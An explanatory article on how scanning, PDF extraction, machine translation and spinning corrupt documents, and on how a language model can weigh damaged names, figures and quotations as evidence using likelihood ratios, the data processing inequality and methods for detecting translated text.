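# How language models should weigh corrupted or machine-translated sources as evidence

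## How do documents get damaged before a language model reads them?

The text a language model reads on the web or in a file has often passed through other software first. A scanner may have converted a printed page to text, a translation system may have translated an article from Korean, or a rewording tool may have replaced every third word with a synonym. A damaged source is a document whose text changed between its author and its reader. The damage usually preserves the gist (what the document is about and roughly what it claims) but is more likely to change the specifics (names, numbers, dates and exact quotations).

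Whether to believe a detail on such a page depends on source reliability and transmission fidelity, which are easy to confuse. Source reliability is how likely the original author or publisher was to be right. Transmission fidelity is how likely a given detail is to have come through copying, scanning or translation unchanged. A national statistics office can be extremely reliable, but a bad scan of its yearbook can still give the wrong population for a town. Copying a rumour perfectly doesn't make it more likely to be true.

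### How a page reaches the model

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) systems fetch documents and give them to a language model to answer from. The system turns the user's question into one or more search queries, and a search engine returns a list of pages. A program downloads some of them and strips out the menus, adverts and layout to leave plain text. If the text is long, the program cuts it into passages and ranks them by how close they are to the question. It commonly does this by comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for texts on similar topics. The system puts the highest-ranked passages in the model's prompt, and the model writes its answer from them.

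By the time a model reads a document, it often has only a string of characters. The smudges on the scan are gone, and the banner that warned of an automatic translation may be gone too. Search ranking does not help much, because it is based on relevance to the topic, and damaged text is generally still relevant. In *Distinguishing Lexical Deviation from Semantic Resilience in LLM-Based Round-Trip Translation*, Kopanov and Atanasova (2026) translated English passages into other languages and back ten times, then compared the embeddings of the results with those of the originals. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, average similarity stayed above 0.85 for every translation system, including one that had turned many passages into nonsense. They were not studying search, but their results imply fairly directly that a wrong figure will not push a page down the rankings.

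### Scans and PDFs

Optical character recognition (OCR) software turns an image of a page into text. It finds the lines, matches shapes to characters, and uses knowledge of the language to choose between characters that look alike. Its errors typically come from misreading shapes. For example, "rn" becomes "m", a worn 8 becomes a 3, the long s in an eighteenth-century book becomes an f, or a decimal point is removed as dirt. Knowledge of the language lets the software correct many ordinary words, such as "govemment" to "government", but helps very little with years, because 1876 and 1878 are equally plausible. Newer OCR systems built on language models produce fewer garbled words, but where the ink is illegible they can supply a plausible word or number, leaving no sign in the text that the original was unreadable.

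Text extracted from a PDF can contain errors even if the document was never scanned. A PDF records which shapes to draw and where on the page, but often not the order in which to read them, so extraction software has to work that out. On a page with two columns, the software may read straight across the gap and join half a sentence on the left to half a sentence on the right. The resulting text can attribute a job or a criminal conviction mentioned in one column to a person named in the other. The software can also separate the numbers in a table from their headings, or join a superscript footnote number to the number before it, so that 12 with footnote 3 becomes 123.

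Text extraction can also garble characters outside the Latin alphabet, as it did in copies of two papers on machine translation of numbers. In a copy of *Investigating Numerical Translation with Large Language Models* (Tang, Yu and colleagues, 2025), the Chinese character for a hundred million, 亿, comes out as the letter Z, so the abstract lists "million", "billion" and "Z" as large units. In a copy of *As Easy as 1, 2, 3* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021), the Greek letter π in some places replaces 万, the character for ten thousand, so "10.01 million" appears to equal "1001 π".

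### Machine translation

A machine translation system, whether a dedicated program or a general language model, typically produces text piece by piece, choosing each piece because it is probable given the original sentence and the words so far. The output therefore tends to read fluently even where the translation is wrong.

Machine translation can damage names while leaving most of a text understandable. *El Departamento de Nosotros* (Khvalchik and Galkin, 2020) compares two Spanish versions of a set of reading-comprehension questions about Wikipedia articles: the raw output of a translation company's system, and a version that had also gone through extensive automatic post-processing. In the raw version, the "US War Department" became the "Departamento de Guerra DE NOSOTROS" (the War Department of *us*) because the system mistook the abbreviation "US" for a pronoun. Sony Pictures became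 "imágenes de Sony", or pictures belonging to Sony. Warner Brothers appeared as "hermanos Warner" in one sentence and "Warner Brothers" in the next, so a reader who did not know the studio could count two firms. Twelve Spanish speakers graded a sample from 0 (not understandable) to 2 (only minor mistakes), and the raw version averaged 1.32, against 1.72 for the post-processed one.

The English original mentions Super Bowls XLVII and XLVIII, but the better, post-processed Spanish version has XLVIII twice in an extracted copy of the paper. Either the translation system or the PDF extraction software may have changed the numeral, and a reader can't tell which from that copy alone.

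Numbers go wrong in translation for more systematic reasons, and the simplest is punctuation. English uses a comma to group thousands and a point for decimals; German does the reverse. The German "85,619 Stunden" means a little over 85 and a half hours. Wang and colleagues tested three systems on this phrase, two commercial and one from a research group, and all three translated it as "85,619 hours", which has the right digits but is a thousand times too large.

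Translating large numbers from Chinese into English requires arithmetic, because English names them in steps of a thousand (thousand, million, billion) and Chinese in steps of ten thousand (万 is 10⁴ and 亿 is 10⁸). To translate 3,500亿, a system has to work out that 3,500 × 10⁸ = 3.5 × 10¹¹, which is 350 billion. Tang and colleagues gave several systems a sentence about a company with $350 billion in assets. Two small models put the assets at $35 billion, and the largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, put them at $3.5 trillion. Google Translate got every amount right but dropped the words "net profit", so its translation gave the company's revenue as both more than $100 billion and $50 million.

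The nine models in the main test translated large units correctly 82% of the time on average from English to Chinese and 78% from Chinese to English, compared with about 99% for plain decimals. One model that scored only 11% pulls down the Chinese-to-English average, and the best model reached 99%. These were open models from 2024 and earlier, so the averages are a poor guide to a leading system of late 2026. They are more useful for judging pages already online, because a page keeps the translation it was given at the time.

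The word "billion" has two meanings. In modern English it means a thousand million (10⁹). The Spanish *billón* and the German *Billion* mean a million million (10¹²), as "billion" often did in British writing until the 1970s. Because the words look alike, a translator might render *dos billones de euros* as "two billion euros", which is a thousandth of the correct amount.

### Round trips

Round-trip translation means translating a text into another language and back. Some people do it on purpose, to make a copied article look new or to produce extra training data. It also happens by accident, when a foreign-language site translates an English press release and an English-language aggregator translates that version back.

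Translating a text into another language and back adds errors that a single translation does not, because the second translation works only from the foreign text. If two English words share one foreign translation, the system has to choose between them without seeing which one the original used. Names are damaged most when the alphabet changes. Russian has no exact equivalent of the English h, so Hughes becomes Хьюз, and a system that transliterates the Russian letters returns "Khyuz". The name of a famous Hughes will probably be restored correctly, because both spellings appear often in the system's training data. The name of an obscure Hughes is more likely to come back wrong, and a reader is less likely to find another page to check it against.

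A quotation translated into another language and back keeps its quotation marks but loses its original wording. One-way translation creates a milder version of this problem. *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) describes a dataset of laws and policies in which the quoted text of 746 clauses from non-English instruments is machine translation. The dataset rightly stores the official originals separately, but anyone who copies one of these clauses without its label presents English wording as a quotation from a statute that contains no English.

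Kopanov and Atanasova's experiment gives a fair idea of what current translation errors look like. They took 200 English passages written by language models and translated them into Bulgarian, Russian, Chinese or a pair of these, then back into English. The translators were an interface to Google Translate and three small language models: OpenAI's 4o-mini and GPT-5-nano, and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. They also compared 54 originals and outputs by hand. Google Translate made the crude mistakes, such as "a crucial global air-conditioning system" for a system that regulates the global climate. The language models' mistakes were harder to notice. In one news passage, Haiku 4.5 preserved everything of substance except that it changed "underestimate" to "overestimate". In a contract, "affiliates" became "subsidiaries", a narrower legal category. All four language-model round trips of a liability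 clause dropped the word "officers" from a list.

Repeating the round trip did less damage than one might expect. With 4o-mini, practically all the loss over ten round trips came on the first. Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5-nano kept getting worse, and by the tenth trip had lost between 5% and 19% of their first-pass score. News got the lowest scores of the ten genres, but this is weak evidence that news is especially fragile, because the automatic metric counted formatting symbols and proper nouns as errors. It gave one nearly unchanged news passage 0.012 out of 1.

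### Spinning

Spinning software rewords a text so that search engines and plagiarism checkers treat it as new. The simplest kind replaces words from a thesaurus without regard to context. It replaces each word of a term separately, so "artificial intelligence" turns into "counterfeit consciousness", an example of what researchers call a tortured phrase. It may also replace names that double as ordinary words, such as Brown or March, and it changes words inside quotation marks. Digits mostly survive because thesauruses don't list synonyms for them. Newer tools use a language model to reword the text, and their errors look more like those of round-trip translation.

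The following news item is a constructed example, as are both damaged versions.

> **Original.** Joan Whitlow, the county engineer, said on 4 March 2019 that repairs to the Marsh Street bridge would cost $12.375 million. "We can't rule out closing it before winter," she told the council.

> **This passage was translated into Russian and back into English.** District engineer Dzhoan Uitlou said on April 3, 2019 that repairs to the March Street bridge would cost $12,375 million. "We do not rule out that we will close it until winter," she told the council.

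> **After spinning.** Joan Whitlow, the province engineer, expressed on 4 Walk 2019 that fixes to the Swamp Street span would cost $12.375 million. "We can't preclude shutting it before winter," she told the chamber.

Each error in the Russian version has an ordinary cause. The name was transliterated into Cyrillic and then back, letter by letter. "Marsh" in Cyrillic is Марш, which is also the Russian word for a march. Russian writes March 4, 2019 as 04.03.2019, which a system expecting the American order reads as April 3. The translation kept the Russian decimal comma, so an English reader sees a repair bill of $12.4 billion. In the quotation, the Russian phrase *до зимы* can mean "before winter" or "until winter", and the translation back into English used the wrong one. A good system would probably make at most one of these errors, but the example combines them to show where each comes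 from.

The spun version reads much worse, but it keeps the surname, the figure, the day and the year. The round trip reads like a slightly stiff news item and has lost nearly every specific. Awkward prose is therefore a poor guide to which details have survived, though it is a somewhat better guide to overall quality. Across the routes that Kopanov and Atanasova tested, the ones with more fluent output also kept more of the meaning. But any particular detail in a fluent text may still be wrong. Of the thirteen high-scoring legal passages they checked by hand, ten contained a change that mattered legally.

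### Why specifics break first

Damage is more likely to remove a document's details than its topic, mainly because topic words are repeated. An article about a bridge mentions the bridge, the river, the traffic and the repairs repeatedly, but may give the cost once. Suppose that damage strikes each word independently with probability *p*. A topic word that occurs *n* times disappears completely with probability *p*ⁿ, while a surname that occurs once disappears with probability *p*. If *p* is 2% and the topic word occurs ten times, the chance of losing it completely is about one in 10¹⁷, compared with one in fifty for the surname. A page with 40 details that each occur once keeps all of them with probability 0.98⁴⁰, or about 45%, so it is more likely than not to contain at least one wrong detail, even though about 98% of its words are right.

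Real errors are correlated. A stain can make a whole paragraph unreadable, and a translation system that misreads a term tends to misread it throughout. This makes the topic less safe than the formula suggests, and it doesn't make the surname any safer.

Whether missing text can be restored also depends on context. A reader or an OCR program can restore the missing letter in "Fra_ce" because only one letter fits, but in "$_2 million" any digit from 1 to 9 fits. Software that fills gaps with the most probable continuation is good at restoring the letter but has almost no basis for choosing the digit.

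Wang and colleagues and Tang and colleagues both point out that a wrong number barely changes standard translation scores, because it is usually the only error in its sentence. A team that tunes its system to such a score has little reason to notice that the system is bad at numbers.

### How much web text is machine-translated?

The figure people usually cite for how much of the web is machine translated comes from *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated* by Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues (2024). They started with an existing collection of sentence pairs rather than running a detector over web pages. Other researchers had built the collection from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, by embedding sentences from many languages and pairing those whose embeddings were close together. Thompson and colleagues then merged pairs that shared a sentence into groups. For example,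 if one pair links "hello" to "hola" and another links "hello" to "olá", the three sentences form one group in three languages. The resulting dataset contains 6.4 billion sentences in 90 languages.

Sentences that existed in more languages had worse translations. An automatic quality score averaged 74.5 for sentences in only two languages and 68.3 for those in eight or more. Thompson and colleagues concluded that machines had made most of the translations of sentences that existed in many languages. The inference is indirect but reasonable, and it fits the origin of some sentences they traced. These came from low-effort articles on subjects such as tips for new boat owners, apparently written in English and translated in bulk for advertising revenue. Languages with little web text were the most affected. Sentences in the ten smallest languages existed in 8.6 languages on average, against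 4.0 for the ten largest.

In the study, 57.1% of the sentences *in these groups* existed in three or more languages. VICE's *A ‘Shocking’ Amount of the Web is Already AI-Translated Trash, Scientists Determine* misreported this as over half of the sentences on the web. That can't be true of the large languages, since the study found that only 9.4% of unique English sentences and 17.5% of French ones had any translation. Even these percentages don't measure how much text is machine-translated, because they include human translations and count both originals and translations.

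There seems to be no newer count of this kind for the whole web, but several recent studies measure something close. In *The Growing Gains and Pains of Iterative Web Corpora Crawling*, Kuzman Pungeršek, Rupnik and colleagues (2026) inspected by hand the 250 sites that contributed the most text to their collections in the western South Slavic languages, such as Croatian and Slovenian. Sites dominated by machine translation, generated text or severe encoding faults supplied 15% of all texts in the 2024 crawl, up from 1% in 2021 and 2022. The study does not separate the three faults, so the share due to translation could be anywhere below 15%.

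Fluent machine translations are also easy to miss. In *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?*, Šuppa, Vykopal and Kopčan (2026) used an AI agent to look for defects in 26.5 million Slovak documents. The agent reported a network of machine-translated sites containing about 74,000 of them (0.28%). A native speaker labelled 14 of these without knowing their origin and found fault with only one. But the labels covered language and usefulness, so a readable translation with wrong figures would have passed.

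Text that language models write from scratch, rather than translate, is now more common. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that about 24% of crawlable pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. *DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) found that at least 13.6% of the sites that Bing's results linked to in 2025 consisted mostly of machine-generated text, a figure that may be more relevant to an assistant that relies on search. Neither study gives a separate figure for translated pages.

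Assistants and their users rely heavily on Wikipedia, and some of its articles are machine translations. *Convergence in Science, Divergence in Religion* (2026) audited 889 articles across many language editions and flagged 13.3% as the work of bots or of Wikipedia's translation tool, including 44 of the 106 Swahili articles. A flagged article is not necessarily faulty, because an editor may have corrected the tool's draft. Volunteers on four African-language editions told MIT Technology Review (2025) that an estimated 40% to 60% of articles in those editions were uncorrected machine translations.

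Language models also introduce translation errors that older systems rarely made, such as swapped sources and added sentences with no source. 404 Media's *AI Translations Are Adding ‘Hallucinations’ to Wikipedia Articles* describes both errors in some of the articles that a non-profit, the Open Knowledge Association, paid contractors to translate with the help of chatbots. A draft about the La Bourdonnaye family, French nobility, cited a specific page of a book for the family's origins. The Wikipedia editor Ilyas Lebleu checked the page and found no mention of the family.

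## How much should a damaged document change a belief?

A damaged page is weaker evidence than a clean copy. Probability theory gives a way to work out how much weaker, and the amount varies from one detail to the next. A reader who believes everything in a bad scan will pick up wrong figures, but discarding the scan also loses the parts that came through intact.

### The likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Suppose a page gives the cost of a bridge repair as $12 million. The ratio is the chance of seeing that figure if the repair did cost $12 million, divided by the chance of seeing it if the repair cost something else. If the ratio is 1, the figure was equally likely either way, so it should not change anyone's belief about the cost.

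The rule for using the ratio is a form of Bayes' theorem, named after the author of Bayes's *An Essay towards solving a Problem in the Doctrine of Chances* (1763):

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds on the claim before reading the page, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. Someone who starts at odds of 1 to 4 and sees evidence with a likelihood ratio of 20 ends at 5 to 1, a probability of about 0.83.

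A printed detail is normally right only if the author got it right and the detail survived transmission. The ratio therefore depends on both the reliability of the source and the fidelity of transmission. Reliability is often similar across a whole page, but fidelity can be nearly perfect for the subject of an article and poor for a decimal point in its second paragraph.

### One figure, clean and damaged

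Suppose a figure could have any of ten values, all equally likely before the source is read. The source gives the correct value with probability 0.95, and when it is wrong, each of the nine wrong values is equally likely.

A clean copy shows the value 7. The chance of this was 0.95 if the true value is 7, and 0.05 ÷ 9, or about 0.0056, if it is something else. The likelihood ratio is 0.95 ÷ (0.05 ÷ 9) = 171. The prior odds were 1 to 9, so the posterior odds are 171 ÷ 9 = 19 to 1, a probability of 0.95.

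Now suppose the page went through a scanner or a translation system that keeps the figure with probability 0.8 and otherwise replaces it with one of the nine other values at random. The chance that the source was right and the figure survived is 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76. The remaining 0.24 is spread over nine wrong values, at about 0.027 each. The ratio falls to 0.76 ÷ 0.027, or about 28.5, and the posterior probability falls to 0.76.

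This leaves out the roughly one in 900 readings where the source is wrong and the damage happens to change the error back to the right value. Counting those cases raises the ratio to 28.7. The table includes them.

| Chance that the figure survives | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the printed figure is true |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 171 | 0.95 |
| 0.99 | 142 | 0.94 |
| 0.95 | 84 | 0.90 |
| 0.8 | 28.7 | 0.76 |
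| 0.5 | 8.2 | 0.48 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.10 |

With a survival chance of 0.5, the printed figure is slightly more likely to be wrong than right, but it is still about eight times as likely as any other single value. That makes it too unreliable to state as fact but useful as a starting point for checking. With a survival chance of 0.1, the printed figure is effectively random, so the reader still has only the one-in-ten chance of being right that they started with.

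Damage weakens evidence from a good source more than evidence from a poor one. The same scanner lowers the ratio from 171 to 28.7 for a source that is right 95% of the time, but only from 13.5 to 8.6 for one that is right 60% of the time. Even a source that never makes a mistake gets a ratio of only 36 through this scanner (0.8 ÷ (0.2 ÷ 9)). So a reader who has a bad scan of the 95% source gains far more from finding a clean copy than from finding an equally bad scan of a perfect source.

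### Other details on the same page

Suppose the page also says in five places that the bridge needs repairs. Because the point is repeated, the chance that it survives the damage might be 0.999. If the source is right 95% of the time on yes-or-no claims, the likelihood ratio is 19 for a clean page and 18.6 for the damaged one. A reader who started at even odds would then believe the claim with probability 0.949 instead of 0.95. The damaged page is therefore nearly as strong as a clean one as evidence that the bridge needs repairs, but it keeps only about a sixth of its force as evidence of what they cost.

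Some words that seem to be part of a passage's gist can be corrupted as easily as a number. One of Kopanov and Atanasova's round-trip translations changed "underestimate" to "overestimate", altering the passage's point but not its topic. If a claim depends on one such word, or on a single "not", a model should trust the claim no more than it trusts that word.

In *A Calculation of the Credibility of Human Testimony* (1699), George Hooper imagined a narrative with six equally notable particulars and a listener who is five-sixths certain that all of it is right. Assuming at most one particular is wrong, there is a five-in-six chance that any error fell on a particular other than the one in question, so the listener can be 35/36 certain of any given one. Hooper made a similar point about written copies. A long copy may well contain a wrong letter, but it is less likely to contain an error that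 changes the meaning, and less likely still to contain one that changes the meaning on an important point.

Copying has introduced errors into Hooper's own essay. One online copy gives each of two agreeing witnesses a certainty of 5/6, and another gives them 1/6. The essay puts their combined certainty at 35/36, which only 5/6 produces, so a reader can tell that the second copy is wrong. Hooper later considers twenty witnesses who each supply half of full certainty. The first copy gives their combined certainty as 2,096,999/2,097,000, and the second gives 1,096,999/1,097,000. His next words, "above Two Millions to one", fit the first copy, so that is apparently the figure he wrote. But his own rule gives 1,048,575/1,048,576, so he had made a mistake, and the garbled figure happens to be closer to the correct answer.

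How much a damaged detail should change a belief also depends on background knowledge. *A model of rational interlocutors* (2026) applies this kind of reasoning, called the noisy-channel model, to conversation. The listener treats the words received as evidence about the intended message, weighing how likely each possible message was to come out as those words and how likely the speaker was to mean it. If the literal reading of a sentence is bizarre and a small slip would explain the wording, the listener does better to assume the slip.

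The same method works on the invented translation from Russian in the previous section, in which a bridge repair costs "$12,375 million". Suppose the odds are 1,000 to 1 that a county bridge repair costs about $12 million rather than $12 billion, and that a translation system leaves a Russian decimal comma in place one time in ten. If the real cost were $12.375 billion, "$12,375 million" would be almost certain to appear. The odds are then 1,000 × 0.1 to 1, or 100 to 1, that the author meant $12.375 million. The method works here because one reading is very implausible, so it would not help in choosing between $12.375 million and $12.575 million.

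### Copying cannot add information

Information theory has a general result about copying called the data processing inequality, which Xie summarizes in university lecture notes as "No clever manipulation of the data can improve inference".

The theorem concerns a chain X → Y → Z, in which Z depends on X only through Y. Here X is the fact, Y is what the author wrote and Z is the copy that the reader sees. Mutual information, written I(X;Y), is the average number of bits that one of these gives about another. The inequality is

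I(X;Y) ≥ I(X;Z)

On average, the copy gives no more information about the fact than the original text did. They give equal information only if someone who already has the copy would learn nothing more about the fact from the original. In the worked example, identifying one value out of ten takes 3.32 bits. The clean figure supplies 2.88 bits on average, and the damaged one supplies 1.77.

Because the result is about averages, it allows for lucky accidents like the one in Hooper's essay. It also assumes that the copier has no other access to the fact. An editor who corrects a garbled population figure using a yearbook does add information, but it comes from the yearbook. A language model that tidies up a garbled page can similarly use information from its training, so it may well restore the name of a famous person. If it has no information about a town's budget beyond what is on the page,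 its tidied version of the budget is easier to read but no more informative. Tidying can even do harm, because it removes signs of damage that might have warned a reader.

Each further copy in a chain carries at most as much information about the original as the copy before it. Sober and Steel (2013), in *Time and Knowability in Evolutionary Processes*, use the inequality to study how much can be learned about a lineage's past from its present state, and how that changes as the time between them grows. A chain of copies can be treated in the same way. If the figure in the example passes through the same kind of scanner repeatedly, with fresh random errors each time, the probability that the printed value is true falls from 0.76 after one pass to 0.61 after two, 0.34 after five and 0.17 after ten. With more passes, it approaches 0.1, the probability before reading the document.

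Hooper had calculated the decay differently, by multiplying the reporters' credibilities together. He compared it to the present value of money due in the future. If each reporter passes on 100/106 of the certainty received, as with money at 6% interest, the certainty falls to half by the twelfth reporter. For written copies he thought 100/101 was fair, which takes about seventy copies to reach half. His product eventually approaches zero, which can't be right as a general rule. A report that has been through too many hands to mean anything should leave people believing what they believed before they heard it, rather than convince them that it is false.

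David Hume worried about the same decay in *Of Unphilosophical Probability*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*. If each step of copying weakens conviction, all of ancient history should eventually become doubtful. Yet it seems absurd that anyone will ever doubt that Julius Caesar existed. Hume answered that the steps are all alike, each depending on "the fidelity of Printers and Copyists", so the mind runs along them without noticing how many there are. This may explain why people still believe in Caesar, but it doesn't justify the belief, since a hundred identical lossy steps still lose information. A better answer is that the histories mention Caesar's existence repeatedly, so it would survive errors that destroyed a troop number or a date.

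The number of steps is also a crude measure of damage. In Kopanov and Atanasova's experiment, one translator caused almost all its damage on the first of ten round trips. A page copied carefully five times can easily be in better shape than one copied badly once.

### Witnesses who are partly reliable

Philosophers have studied the closely related problem of witnesses and instruments that are better than guessing but not perfect. Bovens and Hartmann, in *Solving the Riddle of Coherence*, describe such a source with two numbers. The true positive rate, *p*, is the chance that the source reports a claim if the claim is true, and the false positive rate, *q*, is the chance that it reports the claim if the claim is false. The likelihood ratio here is *p*/*q*, though Bovens and Hartmann use the term for the inverse, *q*/*p*. A source that never reports a falsehood has *q* = 0, and one whose reports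 don't depend on the facts, which they call a randomizer, has *p* = *q*.

A source's general reliability is different from its reliability about a particular report. A source that often stays silent is less useful overall than one that always answers, but if it never makes a false report, whatever it does report is certain.

A figure on a scanned page with gaps can deserve more trust than one on a page without gaps, because scanning software may either leave an illegible number blank or replace it with a plausible one. Suppose one figure in five is illegible. If the software leaves gaps, a fifth of the figures are missing, but each remaining figure is as reliable as on a clean page, with a likelihood ratio of 171. If the software fills the gaps with wrong values picked at random, the likelihood ratio for each figure on the page falls to 28.7.

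Intelligence services have long graded the source and the report separately. Kelly, Budescu and colleagues (2025) describe the Admiralty Code, which British naval intelligence developed during the Second World War and NATO still uses. A letter rates the source from A (completely reliable) to E (unreliable), and a number rates the information from 1 (confirmed by other sources) to 5 (improbable). F means that nobody can judge the source, and 6 means the same for the information. A report graded A5, for example, contains improbable information from a completely reliable source.

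Kelly and colleagues asked 74 intelligence analysts and 175 other people to judge information with various codes. The grades for the source and the information both affected the judgements, and a good grade for the information helped more when the source's grade was also good. Likewise, in the arithmetic above, an intact copy is worth more when the author was reliable. But people find it hard to grade the two separately. Kelly and colleagues cite a 1968 study by Baker, McKendry and Mace in which people assigning codes mostly gave matching pairs such as A1, B2 and C3.

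The Admiralty Code has no grade for whether a message arrived intact. Its number rates how likely the information is to be true, mainly by comparison with other reports. If an excellent agent's message arrived with a garbled map reference, it would need an additional grade for transmission, and that grade would need to be lower for the map reference than for the rest of the message.

### When errors follow a pattern

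The worked example assumes that every wrong value is equally likely, which is rarely true of real errors. Scanners confuse digits that look alike, and translation systems repeatedly mishandle the same punctuation. In *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, Claveau makes a related criticism of Bovens and Hartmann's model, which treats unreliable sources as randomizers.

Assuming that errors are spread evenly simplifies the calculation, but the Bayesian account needs only the probability of each possible reading given each possible original. Suppose a source is always right, and a scanner misreads its 8s as 3s one time in five but reads every other digit correctly. If all ten digits are equally common, the scanner gets 98% of them right. But a 3 in the scanner's output has only a 5 in 6 chance of being correct, and otherwise the original was an 8. Every other digit in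 the output is certain. A reader who knew only the 98% average would trust the 3s too much and the other digits slightly too little, and wouldn't know to check the 3s for misread 8s.

Damage can be harmless if its pattern is known. Bovens and Hartmann point out that a witness known to lie every time is very informative, because one can simply believe the opposite. An online scan of Bayes's essay has "philofophy" for "philosophy" and "reafon" for "reason", because the software misread the long s as an f. A reader who knows this can undo most of these errors. Those that produce another real word, as in "the fame circumstances", are slightly harder to spot, but the context settles them. The scan also gives the journal's dates as "t883-1775", which no such rule can fix. Reading the t as a 1 gives 1883, which is after the journal's closing date, so the year is clearly wrong, but the dates don't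 show what it should be.

Often the reader suspects that the errors on a page follow a pattern but isn't sure. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a translation system misread every decimal comma on a page with ten figures. Each figure is then intact with probability 0.8, as in the worked example, but the figures are either all correct or all wrong. The chance that all ten are intact is therefore 80%, compared with 11% if the errors were independent. Checking one figure against another source also shows whether the other nine are correct.

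The objection does apply to the numbers. Nobody has a table of error probabilities for an arbitrary web page, so a reader or a model has to estimate them from the type of document and its visible faults. The ratios here illustrate how the calculation works, and 28.7 is not a measured value for scanned pages.

### When damage reflects on the publisher

Multiplying 0.95 by 0.8 assumes that damage to the text gives no information about the source. That assumption is doubtful for spun text, because someone willing to disguise a copied article with a thesaurus may also be willing to invent one. Visible spinning is therefore a reason to doubt that the page is based on a real article.

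The two factors don't have to be independent. The probability that the source was right *and* the detail survived is always the probability that the source was right, multiplied by the probability that the detail survived given that the source was right. Both factors have to take the visible damage into account. If 0.95 came from checking pages damaged in this way, it already includes the effect of the damage, and lowering it again would count that damage twice.

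Bovens and Hartmann, in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, show how to handle a source whose reliability is uncertain. They give the instrument some probability of being fully reliable and otherwise treat it as a randomizer. Each report then changes beliefs about both the hypothesis and how reliable the instrument is.

The same approach works for a spun page. Suppose there is a 70% chance that it derives from a real article, with the reliability and fidelity of the worked example, and a 30% chance that the site made the figure up. The probability that the figure is true is then 0.7 × 0.76 + 0.3 × 0.1, or about 0.56, and the likelihood ratio drops from 28.7 to 11.6. The reader can then check a different figure on the page, also with ten possible values, against a good source. If it matches, the chance that the site invents figures falls from 30% to about 5%, and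 the ratio for the unchecked figure rises to 24. If it doesn't match, the chance of invention rises to 62% and the ratio falls to 4.9. The 30% is an assumption, because there seems to be no published measurement of how often sites that spin text also invent it.

In Bovens and Hartmann's model, a second favourable report from the same instrument, on a different test of the hypothesis, can even lower confidence in the hypothesis. This is most likely when the instrument's reliability was already in doubt, it would tend to give favourable reports even if it were broken, and the tests are weak, because the second report is then mainly evidence that the instrument always gives that answer. For the same reason, a language model should be suspicious of a site that confidently gives a figure for every obscure question.

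People seem to reason roughly this way. Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch tested how people revise their trust in a source after it makes a report, and their results support Bovens and Hartmann's model. *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (Collins, Hahn and colleagues, 2018) also treats the source and the message as influencing each other.

How much a damaged document should lower trust in its publisher depends on how the damage happened. A bad scan on a national archive's website usually comes from old software and gives almost no reason to doubt the officials who wrote the document. A clumsy machine translation of a ministry's press release is poor evidence about the ministry, particularly if another site translated it. Spinning, however, normally means that someone decided to disguise the text. All three faults lower transmission fidelity, but only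 spinning gives much reason to lower the estimate of source reliability as well.

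## Can a model tell that a text was machine-translated or spun?

A reader has to notice that a page is damaged before discounting it. Crude spinning is easy to notice because it leaves phrases that nobody in the field would write, but fluent machine translation is much harder to detect. In the most direct test so far, three leading models from 2025 missed most machine translations into English, and their guesses about English text were almost uninformative.

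### Traces of translation

Translationese is the features of wording and grammar that distinguish translated text from text first written in the same language. The term goes back to Martin Gellerstam's 1986 study of Swedish novels translated from English. Some of these features come from the source language, because translators partly follow the original sentence structure. Others seem to come from translation itself, whatever the languages, because translators tend to simplify and to spell out what the original left implicit.

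Later researchers trained classifiers, programs that sort texts into categories, to recognise these habits. *An Investigation of Translationese in the Generations of Multilingual Large Language Models* (Valentini, Wright and colleagues, 2026) lists how well various features worked on their own in a 2015 study by Volansky, Ordan and Wintner, where guessing would be right about half the time.

| Feature | Accuracy on its own |
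|---|---|
| Average sentence length | 65% |
| Average word length | 66% |
| Number of different words divided by total words | 72% |
| Individual pronouns | 77% |
| Punctuation | 81% |
| Function words, such as "the", "of" and "also" | 96% |
| Sequences of three parts of speech | 98% |
| Sequences of three with at least two function words | 100% |

The best features for detection are ones that ordinary readers don't count. For example, Valentini and colleagues found that a low frequency of *auch* ("also") was among the strongest signs that a German text had been translated from English.

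Their own classifier combined most of these features. They trained it on European Parliament speeches, half original and half translated by people, in passages of about 2,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). It was more than 99% accurate in English, German, Spanish and Greek. It also flagged about 90% of machine translations into English, although it had seen none in training. On a stricter version of the data, limited to confirmed native speakers, its accuracy fell to 89% to 97%, and it flagged 61% to 90% of language models' translations into German and Spanish. Quirks of the first dataset may explain part of the near-perfect score, though the stricter German and Spanish sets were also smaller.

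The classifier flagged much text that nobody had translated. It labeled as translated 60.2% of the passages that Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote directly in German, and 37.6% of those by Meta's Llama 3.3. The models may have picked up the style from translated text in their training data, or they may do some of their processing in a form close to English. Either way, a flag doesn't show whether a German page was translated or written in German by a language model. A native speaker who read a small sample of single sentences marked none of Gemini's as translated. The human readers mostly looked for odd words, which the models largely avoided.

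Length is another limitation. Two thousand tokens is roughly 1,500 words of English, which is longer than many web pages and much longer than the passages that a RAG system usually puts in a prompt. Function-word counts that are stable over 1,500 words are mostly noise over twenty.

### Translating the text again

A different approach uses a translation system to test the text. Nguyen-Son, Thao and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Machine-Translated Text using Back Translation*, started from the observation that a first pass through a translation system changes a text a lot and later passes change it less. A text that hardly changes has therefore probably been through such a system already. Their method has three steps:

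1. Translate the text into another language and back.
2. Measure how much the result overlaps with the text that went in. They used BLEU, a score based on shared words and short sequences of words.
3. Give the overlap scores to a classifier, which decides whether a person or a machine produced the text.

One of their examples is a sentence from the European Parliament about a proposal for new rules. After a round trip through French, the human version had changed in many places, such as from "happy" to "pleased" and from "suitable" to "appropriate". Google's English translation of the sentence's French version changed only in its first word, from "When" to "Once". The score for sequences of up to four words was 0.41 for the human sentence and 0.96 for the machine's.

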